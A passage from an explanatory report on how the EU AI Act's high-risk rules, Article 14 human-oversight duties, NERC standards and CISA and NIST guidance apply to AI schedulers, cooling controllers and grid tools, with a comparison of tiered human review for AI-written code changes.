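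Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and it published them in May, before the EU adopted the new definition. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### A rule that saves computing

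If a critical entity used a scheduling rule like the one AlphaEvolve found for Borg, the rule would very probably fall outside the high-risk category. Its only purpose would be to waste less capacity, and the Commission places similar systems, such as AI that optimises a network or predicts its load, outside that category.

The rule may not even be an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the finished rule is a fixed formula a few lines long. The search that found the rule uses AI, but it runs separately from the live machines. This argument is weaker for a learned model that runs inside the scheduler, such as Google's model that predicts how long virtual machines will last.

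A literal reading of the exception for dangerous failures might cover a scheduler if a fault in it could take down a cloud service that an ambulance dispatcher relies on. The Commission looks for a more direct link to physical harm, and when discussing traffic software it treats a loss of service as insufficient. Its reading seems more workable, because the literal one would make a great deal of ordinary cloud software a safety component.

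### A controller that could cut cooling or power

If the same operator lets AI control its cooling plant, it is much less clear whether the controller is high-risk. Its purpose is to save energy, but a failure could overheat the servers.

The new definition of a safety component mentions both people and property, but the exception to the exclusion for optimisation mentions only "health and safety". A controller that could ruin servers without hurting anyone therefore might or might not count as a safety component.

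A lawyer could also argue that the phrase "intended to be used as safety components" in Annex III excludes an energy-saving controller, however dangerous its failure, because nobody intends it to be a safety component. However, that reading would leave the exception with almost no effect. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, accepts that the consequences of a failure can be enough to make a system a safety component.

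AI is more likely to be classified as high-risk if it controls equipment directly. The Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic and suggests improvements. A controller that opens valves is more like the AI that adjusts traffic lights. An independent backup makes a high-risk classification less likely, because the Commission considers whether another system would prevent the harm. Google's cooling plants have such a backup in their local control system, which checks every instruction. Operators therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep their older control systems working.

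For electricity, the examples published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk are hard to reconcile:

| What the AI does on an electricity grid | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies, to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Warns of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads | No |
| Forecasts imbalances, where an error could affect grid stability | No |
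| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |

An advisory tool such as TenneT's GridOptions might fall into either of the table's first two rows, depending on how its developer describes its purpose. AI that switched loads itself would be more likely to count as high-risk than most of the systems in the table.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. An operator that builds its own controller is therefore a provider. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

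- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. That suits live controllers, which may act hundreds of times a day. The commercial cooling trials with BCOOLER had a suitable way to stop the AI, because control returned to fixed rules that could run the plant. A button that switches off the AI and leaves nothing in control would not meet the requirement.

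Less evidence supports the duty on automation bias. People can know about the bias and still miss errors. In Kaufman and Murali's test, programmers recognised only about half of the wrong assertions. To check whether its reviewers do better, an operator could occasionally add a known faulty change to a test queue and record whether they catch it.

Other articles require providers to test a high-risk system against metrics they have set in advance, design it to record events automatically, and make it resilient to faults, for example with a backup. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for infrastructure, where a flaw introduced in January might appear only in the year-end accounts. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's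 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Controllers installed before December 2027

The EU AI Act's rules for Annex III high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

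A system already in use by then is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model, not to each installed unit. A controller installed in January 2028 could therefore be exempt if an identical one was already in use in November 2027.

It is unclear how this applies to a system that keeps changing itself. BCOOLER retrained every day, which altered its predictions but not its basic design. Under the Act, a change to a system that the rules already cover doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Daily retraining within stated limits could probably qualify. A search that rewrites the controller's code would be much harder to describe in advance.

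### Rules for any software change

A scheduling rule that falls outside the high-risk category can still be subject to binding legal requirements. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets cybersecurity duties for providers of cloud, data-centre and content-delivery services, among others. It requires them to document changes to software and settings and, depending on the risk, to test the changes and assess their possible impact before making them. The regulation covers the Borg-style rule more clearly than the AI Act does, and it applies equally to a rule written by a person.

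The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States. One standard, CIP-010, requires companies to authorise and document changes to software on important control systems. For the systems that could do the most harm, they must also test each change before making it. These tests check that security protections still work, so a change that makes the grid run less efficiently could pass them.

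Another NERC standard, PER-003, requires certified operators to fill the control-room positions that keep the grid reliable in real time. Neither standard is specific to AI. A company can use AI to advise its certified operators, but not to replace them in those positions.

### Advice on industrial control

In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI, test it before relying on it, and keep a way to run the plant without it. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions and say that people are responsible for safety.

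NIST, the US standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for all industries. It is voluntary too, and it recommends that organisations assign someone the responsibility for switching off an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. The main demands compare as follows:

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NERC standards | CISA and partners | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
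| Binding? | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Testing | Against measures set in advance | Security tests before changes to the most critical systems | Before relying on the AI | Regular checks for safety risks |
| Fallback | A stop that leaves a safe state | Recovery plans for control systems | A way to run without the AI | A way to fail safely |
| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Changes and security events | Monitoring of the AI's behaviour | Monitoring in production |
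| Human role | Override or reverse outputs | Certified operators in control rooms | Responsibility for safety | Defined oversight duties |

Microsoft's tests of SOL support the requirements for a fallback, since safe defaults and independent checks greatly reduced the damage from a faulty model. The testing requirements are looser. None of these documents specifies how many machines a trial needs, so an operator could comply with a canary release too small to reveal a 5% slowdown.

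### Matching review to risk

Operators still have to decide which changes need a person's approval. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of review for code that AI agents write in regulated industries such as banking. The middle set of assumptions is:

| Kind of change | Human approval | Assumed share of changes | Assumed speed, compared with no oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
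| Functions for which regulators require human oversight, such as credit approval | Before coding and before release | 10% | 55% |
| Other changes that affect customers | Before release | 20% | 85% |
| Internal tools | None, but software monitors the result | 70% | 98% |

Multiplying each share by its speed and adding the results gives 91%. With more pessimistic or optimistic assumptions, the figure ranges from 84% to 97%. Kang offers these as estimates and has no production data. No regulator has confirmed that the proposal meets its rules.

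The result depends heavily on the mix of work. In a hypothetical infrastructure team where 30% of changes needed the strictest review, 50% the middle level and 20% none, the result would be 79% at the same speeds. Even that would require reviewers to keep up, which was difficult at the company where pull requests tripled.

Kang's rules for sorting changes also have gaps that matter for infrastructure. An internal change can go live without human approval even if it is irreversible, unless the sorting software detects a link to a regulated function. A faulty rule for merging a database's files could go live this way and permanently destroy records. An internal change that the software can't confidently classify gets the strictest review, but an equally uncertain change that directly affects customers gets only the middle level, because the software checks for customer impact first.

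A category of change can move to a lighter level of review if it has had 20 releases in a row without a problem, reviewers have rejected less than 5% of the changes, and the compliance team agrees. By the rule of three, 20 clean releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. ECO would have failed the 5% rejection limit in all three of its published categories, even though Google reversed fewer than 0.5% of the changes it released.
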